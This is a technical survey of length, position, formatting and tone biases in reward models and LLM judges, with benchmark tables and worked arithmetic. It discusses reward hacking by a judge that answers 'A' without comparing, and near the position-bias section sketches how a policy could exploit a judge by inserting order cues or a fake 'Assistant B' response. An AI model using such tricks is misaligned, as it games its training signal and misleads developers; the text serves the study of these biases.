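Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that it is a mistake to treat length as a fault on every prompt. They call a query length-sensitive if users typically want a longer, more detailed response, and give "Explain to me like I'm five" as an example. A query is length-neutral if users prefer a direct answer, as with "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" The first example isn't obvious, since a five-year-old might well want the short version. "Neutral" is also a little misleading for queries on which people favour brevity.

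Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), gives the reward model three outputs and combines them:

reward = quality score + w × length score

The quality and length scores depend on the prompt and the response, while the weight w, which multiplies the length score before it is added to the quality score, depends only on the prompt. Training pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and raises the length score's correlation with length. Suppose a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 2.0, and a short answer has 1.5 and 0.5. With w at 0.1, the short answer scores higher, 1.55 to 1.2. With w at 0.8, the long answer scores higher, 2.6 to 1.9.

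Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with an uncorrected reward model and with ODIN on WebGPT.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Error rate when the longer response was chosen | Error rate when the shorter response was chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

They label the last two columns length-sensitive and length-neutral data, but they sorted the pairs by which response won, without reading the prompts. If a labeler picked a padded answer to the garlic question, that pair counts as length-sensitive. So the table shows that ALBM lies between the other two models in how much it relies on length, but not that it recognises which prompts need long answers.

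Bu and colleagues tested this more directly, on a smaller scale, using questions from several Reddit communities, including ones about baking and legal advice. People's ratings correlated with length more strongly in some communities than in others. They then lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other to see how much the reward models' accuracy depended on length. ALBM's dependence on length followed the differences between communities more closely than ODIN's did. However, shortening a response can remove real content, so even a model with no length bias would probably show some dependence.

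ALBM was more accurate than ODIN in every reported comparison, but it did not always beat the uncorrected model. Starting from Llama 3 8B, it scored 63.3%, against 64.5% for the uncorrected model.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether a loss of accuracy after correction is a problem. In the HH data that Zhao and colleagues used, the longer response was the chosen one in 58% of pairs. Their uncorrected model, built on Qwen2.5 7B, was right on 80.7% of those pairs and 56.9% of the others. Correction changed these accuracies to 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. They take the drop on the first group as a sign that the model has given up a shortcut, since always picking the longer response would score 100% on those pairs without any understanding. Bu and colleagues see larger drops under other corrections and conclude that those corrections removed something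 people legitimately care about.

Accuracy on the same labels can't show which of these readings is right, because the labels don't record why labelers preferred the longer response. ALBM has the same problem, since it learns w from those labels. If labelers habitually picked the longer answer to some type of question, w will be high for that type whether or not the length was useful.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, defend a preference for longer responses in tasks such as reports and stories. In all five parts of their benchmark, the chosen responses are longer on average than the rejected ones. They say this needn't be a bias towards verbosity, because detail matters in long-form writing and longer responses often contain more useful information.

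Their figures fit that view, but could also reflect a bias towards length in the language models used as judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models judged the responses in the question answering, document-based answering, chat and writing parts, where the chosen responses are between 33% and 55% longer. In the maths part, where the label depends on whether the solution is correct, the chosen responses are only 5% longer, though this may be because detail counts for less in maths.

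## Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of the slot it appears in. Slot A holds the first response in the judge's prompt, and slot B holds the second. Unlike length, which is a property of the response, the slot depends only on how the prompt orders the responses.

A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it can't favor one for its position in a pair, though it can still react to order within a single text, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. A pairwise judge takes both responses in one prompt. Because language models process text from left to right, the judge processes the second response with the first already in its context, but not the reverse. Swapping the two responses can therefore change which one wins.

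Researchers noticed position bias soon after they began using language models as judges. Early reports from 2023 include *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, and the paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues that introduced MT-Bench.

### How unequal slots teach the bias

Every training pair gives a pairwise judge evidence about position, because one response always comes first. Suppose the chosen response is in slot A in 70% of the training pairs and nothing else distinguishes the responses. The formula used earlier for lists then gives slot A a bonus of ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85, compared with 0.64 for lists in Skywork.

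Some developers train generative judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when their verdict matches the label. The judge is then a policy that controls the verdict, and it is reward hacking if it earns reward by answering "A" without comparing the responses.

The table compares four ways of judging, using calculated figures rather than measurements. In the last two rows, the better response is so clear from the content in half of the pairs that the judge always picks it, and it has to guess on the rest.

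| Way of judging | Reward when 70% of chosen responses are in slot A | Reward with equal slots | Reward only for being right in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "A" | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Always guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Judges content, answers "A" when unsure | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Judges content, guesses at random when unsure | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |

If the better response is in position A in 60% of training pairs, a judge that answers "A" when unsure is right ten percentage points more often than one that guesses at random, so training reinforces the habit. Balancing the positions removes this advantage but doesn't penalise the habit, so training does little to correct a judge that already favours "A". Rewarding the judge only when it picks the better response in both orders does penalise it.

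Even that rule can fail if the judge always answers "A" from the start. GRPO's advantages are all zero when every attempt at a task earns the same reward, so they don't train a judge that never varies its answer to change it.

### The swap test

The swap test runs a judge on the same pair in both orders and checks whether it picks the same response both times. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs. It is right on 80 when the chosen response is in slot A, on 70 when the chosen response is in slot B, and on 60 in both orders. Its average accuracy is 75%, but its consistent accuracy, which counts only the pairs it gets right in both orders, is 60%. Of the other 40 pairs, it is wrong in both orders on 10, right only when the chosen response is in slot A on 20, and right only when the chosen response is in slot B on 10. Its verdict therefore flips on 30 pairs.

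A flip can come from random error rather than position bias. A judge with no position preference that was right 75% of the time, independently on each reading, would be right in both orders on only 56% of pairs. A lopsided split between the two kinds of flip is better evidence of position bias. In the example the split is 20 to 10, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

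Comparing accuracy in the two orders can also miss position bias. Many benchmarks shuffle the answers' positions, so a judge that always answered "A" would score about 50% in either order. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B without judge training. On a benchmark of answers with checkable correctness, the model scored 54.7% in one order and 54.1% in the other, but swapping the order changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs.

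Zhou and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test. They put the chosen response in slot A, keep the pairs that the judge gets right, and count how many of those it gets wrong after the responses are swapped. The judge in the example above would get 20 of 80 wrong, or 25%. Across 11 generative judges, this error rate ranged from 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1 to 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It was just under 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, and 45.8% for Qwen3-8B. This version can't detect a preference for slot B, because a judge that always answered "B" would get no pairs right before the swap.

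Zhou and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning helps judges resist bias. But Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that asking a judge to explain its verdict before giving it made severe position bias more common. The two findings may be compatible, since Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models such as GPT-4o for a brief explanation, whereas DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were built to reason at length.

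Wang and colleagues found that a judge's probabilities still contain useful information when its verdict changes after the two responses swap positions. For example, a response that gets 90% in slot A and 40% in slot B loses one of the two readings but averages 65%. They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. Accuracy was 56.7% when they took a verdict from each order and counted disagreements as ties, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. The two methods differ only on pairs where the orders disagree, so the whole gain comes from those pairs. Averaging improves the final verdict but leaves the judge as biased as before, and it takes twice as much computation as judging each pair once.

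### Training judges on both orders

A judge trained on balanced data can still favor one position. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a pairwise judge of creative writing, mostly in Chinese, from the base version of Qwen3-32B. They took 1,000 preference pairs, put each in both orders, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write critiques and scores. Claude scored slot A higher about 60% of the time, although slot A held the chosen response in exactly half of the prompts. They kept only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, which gave 1,000 examples.

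The judge fine-tuned on these examples favoured slot B, even though the slots were equal and Claude's own preference ran the other way. The tendency may have come from the base model, but Jia and colleagues don't test that.

They then trained the judge by reinforcement learning, again with equal slots, and the share of verdicts for slot A drifted towards 50%. The share still varied considerably from batch to batch, so they weighted the advantage. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favour slot A, correct verdicts for slot A get a weight of 40/50, or 0.8, and correct verdicts for slot B get 60/50, or 1.2. Training then pushes harder towards whichever verdict the judge has been giving less often. The weighting visibly reduced the variation.

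Some of that variation may have been due to chance. Jia and colleagues expected it to approach zero, but that would happen only if both orders of each pair fell into the same batch. In a batch of 100 unrelated pairs with randomly assigned slots, even a perfect judge's share would typically vary by about five percentage points. An average of 50% doesn't prove that a judge is fair. A judge that always answered "A" to questions about poems and "B" to questions about adverts could still average 50%. A swap test would catch this, because swapping the responses would change which one the judge preferred in every pair.

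Whitehouse and colleagues ran swap tests and compared several training methods on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs. In each pair, the rejected response was either a wrong solution to a maths problem or an answer to a distorted version of the user's request. The judges in the table all start from Llama 3.1 8B. The checkable-answers benchmark has about 12,700 pairs, and JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, has 350.

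| Judge | Checkable answers: right in both orders | Checkable answers: flips or ties | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No judge training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Each pair in one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Rewarded only when right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
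| Trained to score one response at a time | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

Showing each pair in both orders made almost no difference on the larger benchmark. This is unsurprising, because random ordering already puts the preferred response in each slot about equally often. The gain on JudgeBench amounts to about 19 pairs, so it could be partly luck. None of the judges were trained on data that deliberately put the preferred response in one slot more often, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm such an imbalance would do.

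Changing the reward had a clearer effect. It cut flips on the larger benchmark from 36.8% to 28.7%, while average accuracy fell by only half a point. This fits the arithmetic, in which the both-orders rule penalises the habit and equal slots don't. But the rule didn't eliminate the bias. On JudgeBench, the judge trained this way was right on 52.3% of pairs in one order and 64.6% in the other. That is about 24 flips in one direction and 67 in the other, which is far too uneven to be random inconsistency.

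The judge in the last row reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. Whitehouse and colleagues trained it on the same pairs, rewarding it when it scored the better response higher. Swapping the responses can't change its verdict, but it can give both the same score, so the table shows ties instead of flips. Much of its lead comes from the strict counting. If ties were settled by coin toss, it would be right on about 58.5% of the pairs with checkable answers, almost the same as the 58.8% average of the pairwise judge trained on both orders. It would still lead by around four points on JudgeBench. In the 70-billion-parameter versions, the pairwise judge is slightly ahead on both benchmarks when counted this way.

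### A judge trained to agree with itself

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reduced flips, but without comparing the two orders. It trained judges without human labels. For each pair, the judge writes eight critiques with verdicts. The method combines the majority verdict with the labels from earlier rounds of training to form a new label, then rewards verdicts that match it. It also gives a small extra reward to critiques that resemble the others.

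The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The middle row is ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels.

| Judge | RewardBench, one order | RewardBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 50.0% |
| Trained on human labels | 80.0% | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 56.1% |

On RewardBench, training on human labels raised accuracy in a single order and accuracy in both orders by similar amounts, so the judge became more accurate but not much less sensitive to order. ConsistRM was barely more accurate than that judge in a single order, but it was right in both orders 2.8 points more often, so its advantage seems to be mainly in consistency. The evidence from JudgeBench is weaker because the five-point gain there is about 18 pairs, and with the larger Qwen3-8B the gain over ordinary training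 shrinks to 1.5 points, or about five pairs.

It isn't clear why this works, since a judge that always answered "A" would agree with itself on every attempt and in every round, and would receive the full reward for its verdicts. Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training labels, but they don't isolate the cause. The method seems to have helped a judge with a moderate bias, but there is no reason to expect it to correct a severe one.

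### A recent judge with little position bias

Most of the judges above are small or older models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used the much stronger GPT-5.2 to compare models trained on the preferences of different groups of people. For each of 3,000 questions, GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers five times, with the order shuffled each time. An answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% for a judge with no position bias. The longer answer won 53.7% of the implied pairwise comparisons, equivalent to a bonus of only about 0.15 if the answers differed only in length.

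With 15,000 rankings, the 4.5-point spread is too large to be due to chance, but it is small. The small spread is all the more reassuring because GPT-5.2 ranked whole lists directly, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed the most position bias when it ranked that way.

However, the spread only measures an overall preference for certain positions. A judge that favoured early answers on some questions and late ones on others could show no spread at all. The agreement between repeated rankings gives a rough check for this. Sana and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.776, which means two rankings of the same answers disagreed on about 11% of pairs. Shuffling reverses the order of any two answers only half the time, so if every disagreement came from those reversals, swapping two answers would flip about 22% of verdicts, close to the rate for Whitehouse and colleagues'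 larger pairwise judge. If most disagreements came from other randomness, the figure would be much lower. The study makes a strong overall preference for one position unlikely in this judge, but doesn't show that order rarely changes its verdicts.

### Whether a policy can exploit it

A policy can't choose which slot its response appears in, so it can't exploit position bias as directly as it can exploit length bias. This is an inference from how the training works, not an experimental result.

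Jia and colleagues, for example, train a writing model that produces a group of responses to each prompt. They pick one response at random as the reference, and the judge compares the others with it. A response earns +1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 otherwise.

If the policy's responses always go in slot A and the judge favours slot A, every response gets the same boost, whatever it says. For example, if the judge gave slot A the win in 60% of evenly matched comparisons, the average reward for such responses would be +0.2 instead of 0. GRPO removes this constant shift by subtracting the group average. Jia and colleagues' method doesn't subtract the average, but adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update. With either method, the bias therefore doesn't train the policy to prefer one kind of response over another.

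Assigning responses to slots at random turns position bias into noise. Suppose a judge picks slot A whenever it can't decide, and it is given four equally good responses. If two of them land in slot A, those two earn +1 and the others earn −1, so training reinforces the two in slot A. In the next batch, chance favors different responses. Over many batches, the bias doesn't favor any feature of the writing, but the noise means training needs more data to find the features that matter.

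The bias can still do harm by hiding differences in quality. If the judge favours slot A so strongly that a slightly worse response also wins there, the better and worse responses earn the same reward, and training does less to steer the policy towards the better one. Judging each pair in both orders recovers some of this information.

Even so, a pairwise judge with some position bias may be safer to train against than a scalar model with length bias. When Jia and colleagues trained a writing model against a scalar reward model instead of the pairwise judge, the responses were about 45% longer and contained seven times as much text explaining or praising the response itself. The two runs used different training algorithms, so the type of judge may not explain the whole difference.

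A policy could exploit position bias by putting cues about order into its own response. It might open with "On reflection, a better answer is" so that a judge reading it in slot B would take it for a correction of slot A. Zhou and colleagues test for a related effect, superficial-reflection bias, by inserting a phrase between the two responses, where a policy couldn't write. A policy might also imitate the judge's layout, ending its real answer early and adding a weak fake "Assistant B" response for the judge to compare it with. If either trick raised the average reward, training would reinforce it. Assigning slots at random wouldn't prevent this, because the cue only has to work in some of the comparisons.

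Position bias can also affect the policy indirectly, when a biased judge labels the preference pairs. Suppose a developer always puts one model's responses in slot A, and that model uses more lists. If the judge picks slot A in 60% of evenly matched pairs, responses with lists win 60% of those pairs in which only that model used one. A scalar reward model trained on these labels doesn't receive the slots as input, but it can learn a bonus for lists of ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41, which a policy can exploit.

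## Pattern bias: formatting, tone and style

Pattern bias means favouring a response for a surface pattern, such as bold text, a confident tone or technical vocabulary. Unlike its position in a comparison, the pattern is part of the response, so a scalar reward model can react to it as easily as a pairwise judge can, and a policy can learn to produce it.

### A catalogue of patterns

JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 types of bias, including the length and position biases discussed above. The table groups them by what the judge reacts to.

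| The judge reacts to | For example | Types in JudgeBiasBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of text | Padding | Length |
| Formatting | Lists, bold text, links, emojis | Beauty |
| Tone | Agreement with the user, confidence, cheerfulness | Sycophancy, assertiveness, sentiment |
| Apparent expertise | Citations, jargon, specific figures | Authority, concreteness |
| Context | A claim about what most people prefer, or "wait, let me think" between the responses | Bandwagon, superficial reflection |
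| Order | The slot a response appears in | Position |
| Identity | A mention of the writer's gender or race | Gender, race |

Zhou and colleagues sort the same types into four groups and illustrate them with the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. "Superficial quality" covers the first four rows of the table. A judge with this bias might accept "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" because it sounds confident. "Context" covers cues outside the responses, such as a note in the judge's prompt that 90% of people prefer the wrong answer. "Presentation" contains only position bias, as when a judge picks whichever answer comes first. "Diversity" covers gender and race, as when a judge marks down a correct answer that opens with a remark about the writer's race.

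### Telling a bias from an error

Zhou and colleagues express their distinction between bias and error, introduced earlier, with a formula for the verdict:

verdict = f(Q, Z, C)

Q is how well each response does the task, Z is the traits of the responses that don't matter to the task, and C is the context in which the judge sees the responses. The judge shows a bias when it reacts to Z or C, and makes an error when it misjudges Q.

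CALM, an earlier benchmark, counts "fallacy oversight", the failure to notice broken reasoning, as a bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which applies CALM's tests to newer models, also treats it as a bias. But Zhou and colleagues count it as an error, because a judge that overlooks a fallacy lacks ability rather than responding to an irrelevant trait.

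A wrong answer that also sounds confident is a harder case. If a judge prefers "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9" to the correct answer, it may have fallen for the word "undoubtedly" or it may not understand decimals. Seeing how it handles the same wrong answer without that word helps to separate the two. A judge that accepts the plain version too has made an error, and one that rejects the plain version but accepts the confident one has shown a bias. JudgeBiasBench builds this check into its measure, the bias sensitivity rate:

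bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were right before the cue and wrong after it / verdicts that were right before the cue

Their one-sided swap test for position bias uses the same calculation, with the swap as the cue.

The measure doesn't completely separate bias from ability. Suppose confident wording adds 0.5 to a judge's score for a wrong answer. A judge that had scored the correct answer 3 points higher keeps its verdict, while one that had scored it 0.2 points higher changes its verdict, although both reward confidence equally. Lukassen and colleagues found this pattern in the typed decision models they mainly studied, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most of the cues mainly flipped verdicts that the model had been unsure of.

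A more capable judge can therefore have a lower bias sensitivity rate even if it rewards confidence just as much. The same 0.5 bonus could still determine which of two answers of nearly equal quality scores higher, and best-of-n sampling will often involve such close comparisons.

Generative judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt, so the rate also counts verdicts that would have changed without the cue. To correct for this, Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition. If 12% of verdicts change with the cue and 4% change without it, they attribute 8% to the cue. They also point out that a test can miss a bias if it puts the cue on the wrong response. For example, a judge that penalizes citations will look robust if only the worse response has them.

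### Removing the formatting

A researcher can often remove formatting from a response without changing its wording. Zhang and colleagues made the test pairs mentioned earlier this way, using prompts from Chatbot Arena and responses from seven open models. The table shows how often five judges chose the version with the pattern, on 200 pairs per pattern. Ties count as half a win, so 50% means no preference.

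| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic, Llama 3.1 8B | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| ArmoRM, Llama 3 8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
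| Zephyr, Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. The two generative judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic, favoured every pattern, while the other three favoured some and not others. FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time, so a policy that added emojis would have gained reward from Skywork-Critic and lost it from FsfairX. Developers can use a list of known biases to decide what to test for, but not to predict the direction of a particular judge's bias.

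The 50% baseline is most convincing for bold text and exclamation marks. Removing a link can remove information, and a list without numbering may be harder to read, so a good judge might prefer the originals. As with jargon, the percentages don't measure the size of the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which the bonus outweighed a difference in content. In one, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred response B to response A, but it preferred A after the researchers put parts of A in bold. Both responses give the correct length, about 148.5 metres, and B's only advantage was its more formal notation, so the bold text had only a small difference to outweigh.

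More recent work finds a similar preference for markdown, which chat models use for headings, lists and bold text. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares markdown and plain versions of the same content. The style-bias scores were 0.76 and 0.72 for two Google models, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five.

Two people judged 30 of these pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. *Judging the Judges* treats this gap as confirmation that the preference is a bias and not a response to better readability. The gap is persuasive evidence for the judge at 97%, but with only 30 pairs the human figure could easily be off by 15 points or more, which could put it close to the judge at 73%.

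### Rewriting the tone and vocabulary

An agreeable tone or technical vocabulary is harder to remove cleanly than bold text, so testing these patterns requires rewriting. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewriting described earlier, in which GPT-4o adds a feature and then removes it. They took this method from a protocol called RATE.

The second rewrite corrects for the effect of rewriting itself. Suppose the original answer scores 2.0, any rewriting by GPT-4o adds 0.5, and jargon adds 0.3. The version with jargon then scores 2.8, and the second rewrite scores 2.5. Comparing the version with jargon to the original would give an effect of 0.8 for jargon, while comparing it to the second rewrite gives the correct 0.3.

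This cancels only the side effects that both rewrites share. The researchers made responses vague by asking for a broad overview that covers many aspects of the topic without going into detail. In the example they print, the vague version is organised under short headings, while the specific version is ordinary prose. Reward models also give higher scores to structured responses, so the headings may explain some of the apparent preference for vagueness.

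For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated two measures over N pairs. In the formulas, 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[r(with feature) > r(without feature)]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ | 1[model prefers feature] − 1[people prefer feature] |

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from that of the human majority. Suppose a model prefers the jargon version in six of ten pairs and people prefer it in four. The skews are 60% and 40%. If people's four pairs are all among the model's six, miscalibration is 20%, but if the two sets don't overlap, it is 100%. An ideal model would have zero miscalibration, so its skew would match people's. That skew needn't be 50%, because people may have good reasons to like or dislike a feature.

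The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. This miscalibration rate was over 50% for vagueness and jargon. It was only about 15% for structure, because people chose the structured version about as often as the models did (89.5% of the time).

The reward models chose the jargon version 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. A model choosing at random would disagree with people on half the pairs, so the high figure for jargon looks more like a failure to penalize jargon as people do than a strong preference for it. The models did prefer vagueness, choosing the vaguer version about 61% of the time.

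The result for structure conflicts with the 57% in *Judging the Judges*. The studies used different questions and different people, and the second was much smaller, so either result could be less typical. The appendix to Bharadwaj and colleagues' paper prints the instruction for removing agreeable language where the one for removing structure should appear. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the researchers used that instruction, their structure pairs didn't isolate structure.

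The human judgements are less reliable for some features than others. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote, so three people choosing by coin toss would score 75% on average. The judges scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, which means that on a single pair their majority was little better than chance. The 40.6% miscalibration for sycophancy is therefore weak evidence against the reward models. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%), though the vagueness judges were the researchers, who knew the purpose of the test.

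Overall rates are more informative for sycophancy, because individual disagreements matter less when averaged over many pairs. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and reward models did roughly the same. Three generative judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. However, Fein and colleagues report sycophancy in their scalar models, along with overconfidence and a bias towards particular models' styles.

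### Labels around the response

A judge's verdict can also depend on what its prompt says about a response. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of explanations and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a sentence about each text's source or date, such as "written by a human expert in the field", and then swapped the labels.

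GPT-4o picked the first of two explanations 72% of the time when the first was labelled as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown source" moved the figure from 62% to 44%. Gemini's largest shift was on stories. It picked the first story 83% of the time when the labels credited the first to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% of the time when they were swapped. Many of the other shifts were three to seven points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

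The judges also had to explain each verdict briefly, and none of the explanations mentioned the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to check for this kind of bias.

Marioriyad and colleagues hold that a faithful judge should ignore labels showing who wrote a response and when. That is reasonable if the judge can assess the content itself. But an explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date, and a reader who couldn't check it would be sensible to prefer a newer one. The standard is easier to defend for stories than for science.

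### Results across the catalogue

For each of the 12 bias types in JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues started with 500 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. For the superficial-quality types, they changed the text of the responses. For gender and race, they put an identity phrase at the start of the chosen response, so a judge biased against that identity might switch to the rejected response. For the context types, they changed only the surrounding text.

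Rewriting can make the worse response the better one, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten and prefixed pairs again and kept only those on which it still agreed with the original human label. This left between 291 and 397 pairs for each of the nine types that concern the text of the response.

If a confident tone misleads Gemini into choosing the wrong response, this filter discards the pair as though the rewriting had changed its quality. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cues that mislead Gemini, and probably underestimates the bias of judges with similar weaknesses.

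The table shows bias sensitivity rates for ten of the 18 judges. The last column averages the nine bias types that apply to both scalar and generative judges, weighted by the number of pairs. Zhou and colleagues report this average for the scalar models, and the averages for the generative judges are calculated here from their results.

| Judge | Kind | Formatting | Confidence | Agreement with user | Citations | Race | Nine types |
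| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Generative | 12.2% | 9.0% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 17.6% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| o4-mini | Generative | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 5.6% | 25.5% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative | 22.4% | 17.7% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 29.5% | 20.8% |
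| Selene, Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 47.9% | 43.8% | 30.0% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 27.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 22.2% | 7.0% | 10.5% | 3.5% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 20.4% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 3.6% | 21.1% | 11.4% |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 46.8% | 21.6% | 13.6% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 20.6% |
| AllenAI, Tulu 3 8B | Scalar | 40.4% | 18.6% | 20.5% | 9.8% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

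Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose generative judges resist bias better than specialised ones. The large generative judges have some of the lowest rates, but size may explain much of this. Qwen3-8B had a rate of 20.8% as a generative judge, compared with 11.4% for the Skywork V2 scalar model of the same family and size. Long reasoning doesn't seem essential, since Kimi K2 answers without it and did better than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

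They also suspect that fine-tuning a generative judge makes it rely more on surface cues. The worst results in the benchmark do come from fine-tuned judges, including Auto-J, which changed 75.1% of its correct verdicts when the cue was specific detail. But most of these judges are built on older, small models. A fairer comparison is between Selene and the model it started from, Llama 3.1 8B. Over all 12 types, Selene's rate was 23.9% and Llama's was 31.6%, so fine-tuning seems to have helped.

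The two generations of Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B are the most relevant to imbalance in preference data. The earlier model was trained on the collection in which responses with lists won 65.5% of discordant pairs. The later model's rate for formatting was less than half as high, and the rate for confidence fell from 21.6% to 6.3%, but the rates for agreement with the user and for race hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to larger and better-filtered training data. Better balance could have contributed, but the developers changed too much between versions to isolate its effect.

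The race results can't show discrimination without a control. When an identity phrase makes a judge reject a good answer, the judge may be penalizing the identity or any irrelevant opening. Lukassen and colleagues include such a control in their own identity tests, which attach a note about the writer to one of the responses. Some of the notes contain only "software engineer", which shows how much any added note affects the verdict.

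All the judges in JudgeBiasBench date from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, alongside two from CALM's original study and eight typed decision models. The 2026 language models were less biased than the typed decision models and hardly changed their verdicts when the responses swapped places. Each typed decision model showed a bias in three to eight of 12 tests. The study counted a bias when a cue changed clearly more than 5% of verdicts beyond chance.

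Emotional tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may not be bias. Both answers in these pairs were correct, and the worse one was only less clear and coherent, so an angry version of the better answer might be less helpful than the other answer.

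Typed decision models cost about one thirty-seventh as much to run as the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for labelling preference pairs in bulk. If a developer used one without testing how tone affects its choices, its bias against emotional answers would skew the labels, and a reward model trained on them could learn the same bias.

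## How a policy exploits a biased reward model

A policy exploits a biased reward model by producing more of the responses that the bias favours. The KL penalty limits this increase, and we can calculate the limit because the penalized objective has an exact solution.

### The odds of a pattern

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the solution in its usual form. For any prompt, the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty satisfies:

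new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The old probability comes from the reference model, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The rescaling cancels when we compare two responses. If one scores w points more than the other, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by exp(w/β).

Suppose the reward model adds a fixed bonus w to every response with a list, and responses with and without lists are otherwise equally good. Every response with a list then gains the same factor over every response without one, so the odds of a list grow by that factor too:

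new odds of a list = old odds × exp(w/β)

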